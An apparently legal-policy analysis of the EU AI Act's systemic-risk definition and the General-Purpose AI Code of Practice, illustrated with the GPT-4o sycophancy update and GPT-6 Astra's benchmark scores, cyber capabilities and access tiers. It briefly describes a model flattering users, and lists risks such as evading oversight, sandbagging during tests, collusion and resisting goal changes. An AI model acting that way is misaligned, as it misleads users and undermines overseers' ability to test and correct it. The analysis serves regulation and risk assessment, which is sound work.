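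The negative effects were also foreseeable. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its Model Spec, a published set of principles for how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy. The company linked the fault to mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour, and the Code includes public mental health among its examples of what may be at risk. Neither account reports how many people acted on bad advice or became ill, so the extent of the harm is unclear. The quick withdrawal doesn't settle how serious the risk was either, because a provider assessing a risk before launch cannot assume that it will notice the fault within days.

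### What has to spread

In English, "that can be propagated" could refer to the risk, the impact on the market or the negative effects, because "can be" has the same form in the singular and the plural.

"Risk" is the head noun of the definition, and some commentary treats the risk itself as what propagates across the value chain. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) argues that any AI system that integrates a model with systemic risk necessarily takes on that risk. Article 3(2), however, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. A harm can spread, but it is harder to see how such a combination could, except in the loose sense that a product inherits the weaknesses of its components.

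If the clause refers to the negative effects, it limits only the second of the definition's two alternatives, and a risk whose impact is due to reach would not have to spread at all. It would be strange for a condition placed at the end of the definition, after both alternatives, to apply to only one of them.

The impact fits better, because the condition then applies to both. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) adopts this reading, requiring that "said impact" can spread at scale. The Code can't settle what the Act means, but the German version of the Act, reproduced in a commentary on Article 3 in *Verordnung der EU über Künstliche Intelligenz (KI-VO)* (Ukrow, 2025), supports the same reading. The German clause has a plural verb, *können*, which rules out the singular *Risiko* (risk), and it comes directly after *erhebliche Auswirkungen auf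 den Unionsmarkt* (significant impact on the Union market). The negative effects are also plural, but they are further back in the sentence.

No single language version is decisive, since all have equal legal authority. The German text also contains at least one drafting slip, as Ukrow points out. Its Article 51 uses a different expression for high-impact capabilities from the one defined in Article 3, while the English and French versions use the same term in both places. Still, the German grammar and the English sentence structure favour the same answer.

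What a regulator would have to show depends on whether the risk or the impact is what spreads. For the risk, it may be enough that the same faulty model can run inside many products. For the impact, the regulator must also explain how the harm would get from one part of the value chain to another, for example from a chatbot to firms whose staff rely on its advice.

### Whether one company's app is a value chain

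Article 3 does not define "value chain", but CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, describes the Act's as having three layers: providers of general-purpose models, providers of AI systems, and deployers or other operators. For ChatGPT, OpenAI was both the model provider and the system provider. Firms whose employees used the app at work were deployers, but people who used it privately were not, because Article 3(4) excludes personal, non-professional use.

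The Act separates these layers by role, so one company can occupy several. Under Article 3(68), a company that builds a model into its AI system counts as a downstream provider, whether the model is its own or somebody else's. An update that passes from GPT-4o into ChatGPT and then to a business customer has therefore crossed all three layers, although only two companies are involved.

A stricter reader could reply that one app is only one path through the value chain, and that "across" implies more. The German text supports this reading with *über die gesamte Wertschöpfungskette hinweg* ("across the entire value chain"). Treating one product as enough in every case also risks making the condition meaningless. People almost always use a model through some product, so every widely used model would meet the condition automatically.

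OpenAI's accounts describe the update only in ChatGPT, and the programmer and blogger Willison (2025) calls the model there a custom GPT-4o. These sources do not show that the sycophantic version reached other companies' products. However, the definition concerns what *can* spread, and OpenAI also offered GPT-4o to other developers. The Code's glossary is similarly broad, since "model" generally covers all the versions that together create the systemic risk, including widely used ones.

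Delivery through ChatGPT therefore probably satisfies the condition, because ChatGPT has business users and the same model is available elsewhere. The argument would be much weaker for a model available only in a consumer app, since its effects would reach many people without passing through any other business.

### From one model to many products, or from system to system

An impact can spread by distribution, when a fault in a model shows up in every product that contains the model and reaches all their users. It can also spread by contact, when one running AI system affects another. For instance, a sycophantic assistant might confirm a customer's false claim and write it into a report, and another company's AI system might read the report and approve a payment. The second system could run on a different model that doesn't have the fault.

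"Value chain" fits distribution much better. It describes companies that supply one another, and recital 101 uses it in that sense in describing how one provider's models may form the basis for a range of downstream systems. Two AI systems that interact on the internet need not share a supplier. "Propagated" alone could describe either kind of spread, but "across the value chain" links it to supply.

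Recital 110 is broader. Recitals help to interpret the articles of an EU law but can't add conditions or duties of their own. Hannes Snellman reproduces the full text, which contains several passages that bear on the two kinds of spread:

- Systemic risks increase with model reach. This supports distribution, since a fault does more harm when more products and people depend on the model.
- International approaches, according to the recital, have identified a list of risks that need attention, among them "the effects of interaction and tool use". The recital doesn't specify interaction with whom, and its examples are control of physical systems and interference with critical infrastructure. Contact with other AI systems fits the words, but the examples do not mention it.
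- The same list includes the risk that models copy themselves or train other models. This is the clearest reference to an effect that passes between models, though it covers only these two mechanisms.
- The list also includes the risk that one event starts a chain reaction that affects up to a whole city, field of activity or community. Contact between AI systems could cause such a chain reaction, and so could a failure that spreads through power grids or hospitals.

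Together, these passages suggest that the legislators considered contact relevant to systemic risk, but they do not show that contact alone satisfies the condition in Article 3(65). An impact that passes between systems clearly meets the definition when it also travels along a supply relationship, as when one company builds another's AI agent into its product. Outside such relationships, a provider could reasonably dispute that the impact meets the definition, although contact may still cause another impact that does spread through the value chain.

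Academic writers emphasise different forms of systemic risk. Karathanasis (2025), in *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP*, treats propagation as the potential of a risk to start in one application or sector and do harm across interconnected systems, which is closer to contagion. Carey compares the Act with financial regulation, where systemic risk usually means that the failure of one institution brings down others that depend on it. He finds the Act's concept wider because it also covers a model's effects on society. The GPT-4o update was of this wider kind because its users were all exposed to the same fault rather than passing it to one another.

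### How the Code sorts the characteristics of a risk

Appendix 1.2 of the Code divides the characteristics of systemic risks into two groups. The essential characteristics restate the definition of systemic risk. The risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, it has a significant impact on the Union market, and that impact can spread at scale across the value chain. The appendix also lists six contributing characteristics to help signatories judge a risk, but it does not weight them or set a minimum number.

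| Contributing characteristic | Meaning | In the GPT-4o update |
|---|---|---|
| Capability-dependent | The risk increases with capabilities or emerges at their frontier | Partly, because a better conversationalist may earn more trust |
| Reach-dependent | The risk increases with the model's reach | Yes |
| High velocity | Harm can come quickly, possibly faster than mitigations | Yes, since the rollout took two days and the first fix came two days later |
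| Compounding or cascading | The risk can trigger other systemic risks or chain reactions | No evidence |
| Difficult or impossible to reverse | The changes persist or take extraordinary effort to undo | Mixed, because OpenAI could restore the model but not undo what users had done on its advice |
| Asymmetric impact | A few actors or events can cause disproportionate harm | Yes, because one company's update affected a very large user base |

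The total harm from sycophancy depends on how many people use the model. If, hypothetically, one user in 100,000 made a seriously harmful decision because of a sycophantic answer, a chatbot with 50,000 users would probably cause no such decisions. One with 500 million users would cause about 5,000, even though the risk to each user is the same.

In a cascading risk, one harm causes the next. If a chatbot encouraged thousands of people to sell the same investment, the falling price could hurt others who had never used the chatbot and lead them to sell as well. The GPT-4o accounts describe no such cascade. Of the characteristics in the Code, this one is the closest to the chain reaction in recital 110. A cascade between AI systems would strengthen the case that a risk is systemic, but it would not replace any of the three essential characteristics.

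The Act treats reach as one of two possible causes of a market impact, but the Code treats it only as a contributing characteristic. Under the Code, a fault in a popular but mediocre model therefore does not become a systemic risk just because many people use it. In practice, this settles for signatories a question that the Act leaves open for designation.

A signatory that found a fault like GPT-4o's today would have to decide for itself whether the risk is systemic. Of the four risks that every signatory must assess, harmful manipulation is the closest. Samwald and colleagues define it as the *strategic* distortion of beliefs or behaviour through the targeting of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. Their description includes extended conversations and users who don't notice the influence, but OpenAI had no such strategy and the model had no particular target. The risk would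 fit more naturally in the open part of the procedure, where signatories list other possible risks, including those to public mental health, and check them against Appendix 1.2. A provider that read "specific to high-impact capabilities" strictly could drop sycophancy at that stage.

### Criticism of the definition

The wording was drafted in a hurry. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* traces the category of systemic risk to the provisional agreement of December 2023, near the end of the negotiations. Ukrow adds that "high-impact capabilities" did not appear in the definitions that the Commission, Council or Parliament brought to the final talks.

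Karathanasis considers the result ambiguous and partly repetitive, because "high-impact" capabilities, which describe where a risk comes from, are easy to confuse with "significant impact" on the market, which describes how far its effects extend. He worries that providers will exploit the ambiguity by arguing that a serious risk is not quite "systemic" or doesn't fit the Code's categories. For example, a provider could accept every fact about the GPT-4o update's sycophancy and still argue that flattery has nothing to do with leading capabilities. Tech Policy Press' *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act* makes the related complaint that the Act treats systemic risk as a settled concept although technical and policy experts still dispute it.

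Carey goes further and argues that the Act builds uncertainty into the law. The standard for high-impact capabilities moves with the most advanced models, so companies can learn little from it about which harms the legislators wanted to prevent. They have to decide for themselves which risks to prioritise, and he expects them to favour risks they can measure technically over harder ones, such as risks to fundamental rights. As evidence, he cites the third draft of the Code, which put fundamental rights among the optional risks. The final version partly addresses his concern because signatories must now consider such risks when they compile their list, but discrimination and privacy are still not among the four risks they must always assess.

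The best reply is that a precise list of risks would have become outdated. The GPT-4o update passed OpenAI's evaluations because they tested for known problems and sycophancy was not among them. An open definition obliges a provider to look for risks that its tests leave out. Samwald and colleagues adopt this approach in the Code's recitals, where signatories agree to interpret their commitments in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risks, and to resolve doubts about the risk categories in good faith, considering the probability and severity of harm. *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation* treats the management of systemic risks as a distinct regulatory approach that the AI Act shares with the Digital Services Act. The Digital Services Act is vaguer still, since, as Carey notes, it doesn't define systemic risk at all.

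This reply works better for cooperative companies than for reluctant ones. Only signatories have accepted the Code's rule of interpretation, and good faith is hard to enforce. A provider facing a fine could also fairly object that it could not have known that flattery counted.

Carey's other main objection is that the Act treats systemic risk as a property of models, although the risk does harm only through systems, and few rules apply to systems outside the high-risk categories. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act*, a set of comments on the Code's first draft, similarly warned against assessing models without regard to context. The objection fits a general chatbot like ChatGPT well, because the Act's rules for systems would mostly have required OpenAI to tell users they were dealing with AI. But OpenAI was also the model's provider, and Article 55 covers systemic risks from a model's use, so the company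 could not have ignored a systemic risk merely because it appeared in the app. The gap is wider when one company supplies the model and another runs the product. Carey hesitates to close it by giving downstream companies more duties, since that could overburden small firms and spread responsibility across too many companies.

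## GPT-6 Astra and the Code's treatment of tools and other affordances

On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize, a foundation that builds reasoning tests for AI, published two scores for OpenAI's new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with one set of supporting software and 99.9% with another. Both scores come from the same model in different surroundings, whereas the GPT-4o update changed a model's tendencies and left its surroundings the same. The Code treats a model's surroundings, including supporting software, as a possible source of systemic risk, and signatories must consider them at several points in their assessment.

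### One model with two kinds of scaffolding

ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. The player has to explore each game, infer its rules and goal, and plan a solution. Human testers could solve all of them. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with a human baseline, so Astra's 62.7% is not the share of games it solved.

A language model can only play such a game through scaffolding, which ARC Prize calls a harness. The harness shows the model the state of the game, passes the model's move back to the game and determines what the model remembers on the next turn. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses two features that OpenAI designed for its own models. One keeps the model's private reasoning from one turn to the next, and the other, which OpenAI calls compaction,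 condenses long conversations.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why memory matters here. In July, the company examined how an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had played in the official harness of the time, which discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. The model could see past moves and some brief notes but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every turn. With retained reasoning and compaction, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI had an obvious interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra suggest the same effect.

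| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

Astra's two headline scores, which are 37 points apart, were measured at different effort levels. It scored 62.7% in the standard harness at maximum effort and 99.9% in the adapter at a lower setting. At equal effort, the gap ranges from 36 to 81 points. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with reasoning switched off than in the standard harness at maximum effort. The adapter runs cost less at every effort level.

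OpenAI uses both features in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool, so the lower score comes from a setup that users of those products don't have. A test can therefore greatly understate the performance users will get if the tester's scaffolding differs from the product's.

As ARC Prize describes it, the adapter gives the model back its own earlier work and adds no knowledge of the games, so the gap does not show that the adapter solved the puzzles for the model. The model already had the ability, but much of it did not show under the standard harness. The gap is unlikely to be this large on every task, because these games depend on memory over many turns. A model that answers a single exam question would probably gain little. High scores on puzzle games are not in themselves evidence of danger. ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, and it does not claim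 that Astra is artificial general intelligence.

Which score to use depends on the purpose. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize told OpenAI in July that its official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons between companies fair. That is a good reason for a benchmark, but a regulator who wants to know what a model can do for its users needs a score obtained with the product's settings. Many reports mixed the two kinds of score by comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which Sol got in the standard harness. The Next Web admits that its own launch coverage made this mistake.

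In both harnesses, Astra could only make moves in the game. ARC Prize also tried a third harness, PRO-LONG, in which the model could write and run its own programs. Astra built a set of tools for each game. In a maze with guards, it first wrote a navigation program, then added others for combat and moving patrols. Human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

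### Restricting who can use Astra's cyber skills

OpenAI also gave different customers access to different Astra abilities. *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability under the company's own safety policy. OpenAI meant that, "with the right tools and access", Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

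OpenAI still planned to release most of the model's capabilities widely. Its *GPT-6 Astra* announced a rollout to a limited set of organisations first and then, within days, to paying ChatGPT users, the OpenAI API and two cloud platforms. Only a small group of testers continued to have access for advanced cybersecurity work, with wider access to follow through a programme called Daybreak Blue. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the testers included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but the company declined to name those organisations.

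Human oversight of Astra varies too. OpenAI runs a monitor that can interrupt the model when it seems to be exceeding its authority. In ChatGPT or Codex, the user may then review the action and let the model continue, but on the API the task stops.

The Code treats release strategy as both a source of risk and a way to reduce it. Measure 5.1's examples of safety mitigations include limiting API access to vetted users and widening it gradually based on monitoring, which is close to OpenAI's plan. But restricting access does not make the model less capable. Signatories must define their risk tiers by capabilities, though they may add other criteria, so a model with Astra's cyber skills could remain in a high tier however few people could use them. The restriction matters when the provider decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It also works only while the provider controls access,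 since anyone who stole the weights could use the model without going through Daybreak Blue.

### The Code's list of risk sources

Appendix 1.3 of the Code gives a non-exhaustive list of possible sources of systemic risk, meaning factors that could give rise to such a risk alone or in combination. Samwald and colleagues sort them into capabilities, propensities, and a mixed group of affordances and other sources.

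The fourteen capabilities are:

- offensive cyber skills, and skills that help people acquire chemical, biological, nuclear or other weapons;
- abilities that could seriously and persistently infringe fundamental rights, and abilities to manipulate, persuade or deceive;
- operating autonomously, learning new tasks, and planning over long periods;
- reasoning about itself (for instance, recognising a test), evading human oversight, copying or improving itself, and automating AI research;
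- handling several modalities, using tools, and controlling physical systems.

The ten propensities are misalignment with human intent, misalignment with human values, a tendency to use capabilities harmfully, a tendency to hallucinate or misinform, discriminatory bias, unreliability, disregard for the law, harmful resistance to changes in the model's goals, collusion with other AI systems, and conflict or poor coordination with them.

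The third group has thirteen entries.

| Affordance or other source | Meaning or example |
|---|---|
| Access to tools, computing power or physical systems | Tools include other AI models, and physical systems include critical infrastructure |
| Scalability | The model can process large volumes of data, answer fast or run many tasks in parallel |
| Release and distribution strategies | Open download, or an API for vetted customers only |
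| Level of human oversight | How much the model does without a person's approval |
| Vulnerability to removal of guardrails | An attacker can strip out the model's safeguards |
| Vulnerability to exfiltration | The weights can leak, or someone can steal them |
| Lack of infrastructure security | The provider protects its computers poorly |
| Number of business users and end-users | Includes end-users of AI systems that contain the model |
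| Balance between offence and defence | How many attackers there may be, how able they are and what motivates them |
| Vulnerability of the affected environment | The social or ecological setting that the model may affect |
| Lack of explainability or transparency | People cannot find out why the model behaved as it did |
| Interactions with other AI models or systems | Two companies' agents negotiate with each other |
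| Inappropriate use | Someone uses the model for a task it is unsuited to |

The Code does not specify which of these entries are affordances. Tool access and human oversight clearly are, because they determine what the model can do in a given setting. No change to the model's setting can alter an attacker's motivation. Providers also have more control over some entries than others. OpenAI decides which tools ChatGPT has, but it can only estimate how many capable attackers there are.

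Signatories do not have to write a separate assessment of each entry. Under Measure 2.1, the sources help them decide which of the possible risks they have listed are systemic. For the four risks that every signatory must assess, affordances matter mainly later, when the signatory models how harm could occur and tests the model.

### Ability and opportunity

Appendix 1.3 includes autonomy and tools under both capabilities and affordances. The capabilities include operating autonomously and using tools (for example, "computer use"). The affordances include access to tools and the level of human oversight, for which the Code gives the model's degree of autonomy as an example. The appendix also lists control of physical systems as both an ability and a kind of access.

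The paired entries cover separate facts, because a model may be skilled at using a web browser but run in a chatbot without one, or have a browser and use it badly. The skilled model can't do harm through a browser until someone connects it to one, which may take a developer an afternoon. The unskilled model can already cause accidents but is a poor tool for an attacker. OpenAI's definition of Astra's cyber level combines skill and access, since it describes what the model can do once it has the right tools and access.

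Listing both a model's ability to use tools and its access to them closes two loopholes. If only ability counted, a provider could connect a finished model to new tools and claim that nothing relevant had changed. If only access counted, a provider whose own app had no tools could skip testing tool use, even though customers could add tools through the API. When a model's weights are downloadable, anyone can give it tools, so the provider's remaining influence is mostly over its ability to use them. Annex XIII, by contrast, mentions autonomy and tools only within a broader criterion for designation and doesn't separate ability from access.

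The memory that made such a difference to Astra's scores fits the Code's description of affordances and related sources, even though the list does not name it. That description covers model configurations and the context in which a provider offers the model.

### How the drafters arrived at the list

The division into capabilities, propensities and affordances predates the final Code. The independent experts presented their first draft on 14 November 2024, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. In its questionnaire on that draft, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the AI Office asked for comments on separate passages about the types, nature and sources of systemic risks. Appendix 1 still follows this order.

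The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (December 2024) already has the three groups of sources and most of the final entries. Several entries were later moved between groups or expanded.

| Entry | Second draft | Final Code |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Capability and affordance | Capability and affordance |
| Tools | Affordance | Capability and affordance |
| Physical systems | Affordance | Capability and affordance |
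| Modalities | Affordance | Capability |
| Scalability | Capability | Affordance |
| Number of users | Business users and end-users | Adds end-users of AI systems that contain the model |

Scalability and modalities swapped groups, which suggests that the boundary between the groups is not sharp. The addition to the entry on users matters more, because it means that someone who uses a product built on the model counts towards the model's reach, at least as a source of risk, even if they have never heard of the model. Interaction with other AI systems was also in the second draft, both as an affordance and in the propensities for collusion and conflict.

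The role of the list changed too. In the second draft, signatories committed to considering these sources when they analysed a risk. Under the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), their analysis would still take into account "model affordances" and the context in which people might use the model. CADE's *EU Releases Third Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* dates this draft to 11 March 2025. In the final Code, signatories use the list to identify risks, and separate rules on testing and reporting cover affordances in more detail.

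The word "affordance" comes from psychology, where James Gibson used it for what an environment offers an animal. In 2023, Lee Sharkey and colleagues used it in AI auditing for the resources and opportunities to influence the world that are available to a system. An auditor who follows this approach examines both what a system has learned and what it can do with a particular set of permissions and connections. The Code uses the term in a similar sense, but it is uncertain whether the drafters took it directly from the 2023 work.

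### Testing a model with the tools it will have

Signatories assess a model throughout its life. Under Measure 1.2, they run lighter evaluations at "trigger points" that they set in advance. These evaluations can be automated and need not meet the standards for full testing. A trigger point can depend on time, training compute, the stage of development, user access, affordances or inference compute (the computing power a model uses while it answers). Opening Astra's cyber features to a larger group would be a natural trigger point based on user access, and connecting the model to a new tool would be one based on affordances. If the results are worrying, the provider has to widen the assessment or run the full process.

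The Code gives these only as examples, so a provider could base its trigger points on time and training compute alone. Adding tools would then not prompt a lighter evaluation. The main check is that signatories must describe and justify their trigger points in the Safety and Security Framework, which the AI Office can read in full.

The rules for full evaluations leave less choice. Appendix 3.2 covers elicitation, which means getting a model to show everything it can do. Signatories must minimise the risk that testers fail to bring out an ability and the risk that the model hides one because it detects the test (sandbagging). The methods include fine-tuning the model, improving its instructions, and adapting its scaffolding, tools and computing time.

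At a minimum, testers must be as good at eliciting the model's abilities as the attackers in the relevant risk scenario, and they must match the context in which the provider expects people to use the model, for example with equivalent scaffolding or tool access. To work out that context, the provider looks at integrations planned or being considered for the model. It also looks at existing integrations of similar models that it knows about, if it cannot rule out that people will use its own model in the same way.

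Under the second standard, OpenAI could not rely only on tests that resemble ARC Prize's standard harness, because ChatGPT and Codex retain the model's reasoning. There is no sign that it relied only on such tests for cyber risk. OpenAI notes that its published results on developing exploits reflect Daybreak Blue access, where the model can do more than in the normal product.

The clause on similar models covers more than a provider's own plans. Suppose a competitor launches a model like Astra in an app that can't run code. If the competitor knows that developers connect such models to code sandboxes like the one in PRO-LONG, it should test its own model with a sandbox too, unless it can rule out that use, which a provider that sells API access will rarely be able to do.

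The provider does not have to test every product, however. Known integrations "inform" the choice of test conditions, and a few representative setups could be enough. A provider also can't match its tests to an integration it doesn't know about, although Measure 3.1 requires it to gather outside information through methods such as web searches and market analyses. The Code's general rule on evaluations refers to capabilities, propensities, affordances "and/or" effects, but a provider that read this as permission to leave affordances out would have trouble reconciling that reading with the minimum standards in Appendix 3.2.

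### Why versions with different tools are one model

Under the Code's glossary, one model can have many versions, which may differ in fine-tuning, tools or safeguards. A risk assessment generally has to cover the widely used versions, the most advanced versions, and the corresponding versions with few or no safeguards.

Astra shows why the drafters needed such a broad definition. If its public version and its Daybreak Blue version were separate models, OpenAI could argue that the public version was safe because of its safeguards and that Daybreak Blue was safe because it had few users. Neither assessment would necessarily cover the risk of an attacker removing the safeguards from the public version, which has many users. And if the definition ignored tools, a provider could test the bare model and treat a browser or code sandbox as a product feature rather than part of the model.

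The Code's glossary specifies which configurations of a model signatories are to consider when they assess the model's risks. A provider might object that a model with a browser is already an AI system and so lies outside the Code, which applies only to models. The definitions in Article 3 of the Act do override the glossary where the two conflict, but there is no clear conflict here. The glossary does not redefine systems as models, and it fits the Commission's own broad definition of a model.

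When signatories compare models, "model" means a single version. This definition applies in Appendix 2, which lets a provider skip some work, such as external testing, if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already passed assessment. The new model must not score higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences, and must not lead to a materially different risk scenario. There must also be no known difference in affordances that could foreseeably and materially increase the risk. Equal test scores are therefore not enough if only one version can run code.

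### When new tools require a new Model Report

A Model Report must describe the foreseeable conditions under which its justification for accepting the model's risks would fail. Measure 7.6 requires an update when there are reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. The examples of such grounds include:

- a material change in capabilities, propensities or affordances, for instance through further training, access to additional tools or more inference compute;
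- a material change in how people use the model or integrate it into AI systems;
- a serious incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one;
- new developments which suggest that the earlier assessment was materially inaccurate.

When the provider updates the document, it must also repeat the full risk assessment, though it can reuse any earlier parts that are still appropriate.

Much depends on the word "material", which the Code does not define. Letting a chatbot run programs on a company's network clearly could affect the risk of a cyberattack, while giving it a calculator hardly would. The switch to retained reasoning and compaction is harder to classify because it adds no tool, and a higher score in puzzle games doesn't prove a greater systemic risk. But a provider that discovered such a large effect after launch would have reason to check whether the same lack of memory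 had weakened the model's results in earlier tests for dangerous capabilities. If it had, the last ground on the list could apply even though the product had not changed.

The provider makes the first judgement about whether a change is material, and it could add a series of small tools without ever calling one of them material. The Code limits this by requiring a signatory to send the AI Office a new report on its most capable models on the market at least every six months. The signatory can skip the report if the model's capabilities, propensities or affordances have not changed, and that exception does not include the word "materially". It can also skip the report if the model is similarly safe for every identified risk, or if it will surpass the model with a more capable one within a month.

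The deadline for an update depends on where the change comes from. A provider that deliberately changes its model must complete the full assessment and the updated report before offering the changed version on the market. In other cases, such as when another company has added the tools, the provider has a "reasonable amount of time" after it becomes aware of the grounds for an update.

### An example: adding computer control

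Suppose a company that has signed the Code sells a chatbot built on its own model, which has systemic risk. The chatbot can search the web but cannot act outside the conversation. Six months after launch, the company wants to let the model control the user's computer by reading the screen, moving the mouse and typing.

The company should first look at its original assessment. Appendix 3.2 required it to take computer control into account in the original tests if it was already considering the feature before launch, or if it knew that similar models had it and could not exclude a similar use of its own model. If those tests covered computer control, the company may have to redo little. If it tested only the chatbot, the change is almost certainly material, because the model could now use any program that the user can.

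| When | What the company has to do |
|---|---|
| During development | Run lighter evaluations if the prototype reaches one of the company's trigger points |
| Before release | Look for new risks, and revise the scenarios for those already identified |
| Before release | Test the model with computer control and realistic scaffolding |
| Before release | Test the safeguards, including against people who try to get around them |
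| Before release | Decide whether the risks are acceptable and, if they are not, add mitigations and assess again |
| Before release | Complete the updated Model Report, with a list of what changed and why |
| Within five business days of confirming the report | Give the AI Office access to it |
| After release | Monitor the model, and update the report again if new grounds appear |

The amount of new work differs from risk to risk. For cyberattacks, the old scenario might have been that the model writes harmful code and a person runs it. With computer control, the model could do both, so the company needs a new scenario and new tests. For loss of control, the company has to consider what the model might do while the user is away from the screen. Manipulation could become more serious if the model can run social media accounts by itself. Much of the earlier work on biological weapons may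 still be valid, because computer control adds little to what the model knows about pathogens, but the company would still have to check whether it helps someone order materials or operate laboratory software.

Independent external evaluators must also test the version with computer control, unless it counts as similarly safe for the risk in question or the company cannot find suitable evaluators despite searching early. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, so the company has to start them weeks before launch. The company might make the risk acceptable by having the model ask for confirmation before it sends messages or installs software, or by offering the feature to a small group first. Both measures change an affordance, and the company has to show in its tests that they work.

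If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company may deliver the updated report up to 15 business days late. In that case, it must provide an interim report without delay, giving its reasons for going ahead and describing any material changes to the overall risk landscape. The company must still complete the assessment before it releases the feature.

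## ChatGPT and the provider's own products

The company in the computer-control example sold a chatbot built on its own model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. Under Recital 97 of the AI Act, if a provider builds its own model into its own AI system and makes that system available on the market, the model counts as placed on the market too. Such a company therefore can't avoid the duties for models by arguing that its customers only buy a chatbot and that the model is just a component.

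### Why offering a chatbot places its model on the market

Under Article 3, placing a model on the market means making it available in the Union for the first time, and making it available means supplying it "for distribution or use" in the course of a commercial activity. ChatGPT's users use the model, although it runs in data centres and they never receive a copy. The definition includes free supply, so it also covers the many users who pay nothing. The Act applies to providers wherever they are based, including American companies such as OpenAI.

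The European Commission's Guidelines give nine examples of placing a model on the market. Two of them, a chatbot with a web interface and a mobile application in an app store, match ChatGPT. The Commission adds that each case needs its own assessment, but it is hard to see why ChatGPT would fall under neither example.

A recital can't go further than the articles, and a provider could still ask whether recital 97 does. For a public chatbot it probably doesn't, since the definition already includes supply for use. The rule prevents a company with hundreds of millions of users from escaping Chapter V by closing its API and offering the model only through its own app, where it would reach nearly as many people. It makes little difference to OpenAI, which also sells its main models through an API, but it matters more for a company that keeps its best model for its own products.

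### Duties for the model and for the system

Under recital 97, the duties for models apply "in addition to those for AI systems". OpenAI therefore has two sets of duties for ChatGPT. The table assumes that the model has systemic risk, as OpenAI's leading models presumably do.

| OpenAI's role | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Documentation, information for downstream providers, copyright policy, summary of training content (Article 53) | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models on the market before August 2025 |
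| Model provider | Evaluation, assessment and mitigation of systemic risks, incident reporting, cybersecurity (Article 55) | The same dates |
| System provider | Avoid prohibited practices, such as certain harmful forms of manipulation (Article 5) | 2 February 2025 |
| System provider | Support AI literacy among staff (Article 4) | 2 February 2025, with softer wording since 27 July 2026 |
| System provider | Let people know that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious (Article 50(1)) | 2 August 2026 |
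| System provider | Mark generated text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable way (Article 50(2)) | 2 December 2026 for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 |
| System provider | Prevent sexual images of real people without their consent, and child sexual abuse material (Article 5, as amended) | 2 December 2026 |
| System provider | Meet the high-risk requirements, if ChatGPT falls into that class through its uses | 2 December 2027 |

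ChatGPT is probably already subject to the duty to tell users that they are talking to an AI, because the amending regulation gives older systems extra time only for marking their output. Mayer Brown, however, says the duty applies to systems placed on the market after 2 August 2026, which would exclude ChatGPT.

A short notice may be enough for an ordinary chatbot, but agents must disclose more under the Commission's final guidelines on Article 50, adopted on 20 July 2026. According to Mayer Brown, an agent must disclose both that it is artificial and whom it is acting for. If its provider can't be sure whether it will interact with people, the agent must identify itself by default wherever contact is reasonably likely. For example, an assistant that phones a restaurant to book a table would have to tell the person who answers that it is an AI and whom it is booking for.

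The guidelines are more lenient on marking. They may exempt content that people consume immediately and that leaves no record, if marking is not technically feasible and the people exposed to the content know it is AI-generated. A live voice conversation with ChatGPT might qualify, but an image that the user can save and share would not. Article 50 also places duties on deployers, so a firm that publishes a deepfake made with ChatGPT, rather than OpenAI, must disclose that it is a deepfake.

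The new ban on sexual images depends much more on how a product works. It comes from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. A provider breaches the ban if its system exists to make such images, or if they are a foreseeable and reproducible result of the system's design, training or user-facing functions and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. The second case is relevant to a general chatbot that edits photographs. The recitals list refusal training, filters, usage restrictions and abuse detection as possible safeguards. Refusal training changes the model, while the others mostly change the product around it, so a company that controls both can choose which to change.

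Article 50 requires disclosure, and the image ban concerns one kind of content. Neither requires OpenAI to assess how ChatGPT might affect its users or society. The Act requires such an assessment of AI systems only if they are high-risk.

### When a general-purpose chatbot counts as high-risk

Article 3(66) defines a general-purpose AI system as one that is based on a general-purpose model and can serve a variety of purposes, both directly and when integrated into other AI systems. ChatGPT fits this description well. The label carries no separate list of duties, but it makes clear that a system with many uses can still fall under the rules on marking content and on high-risk uses.

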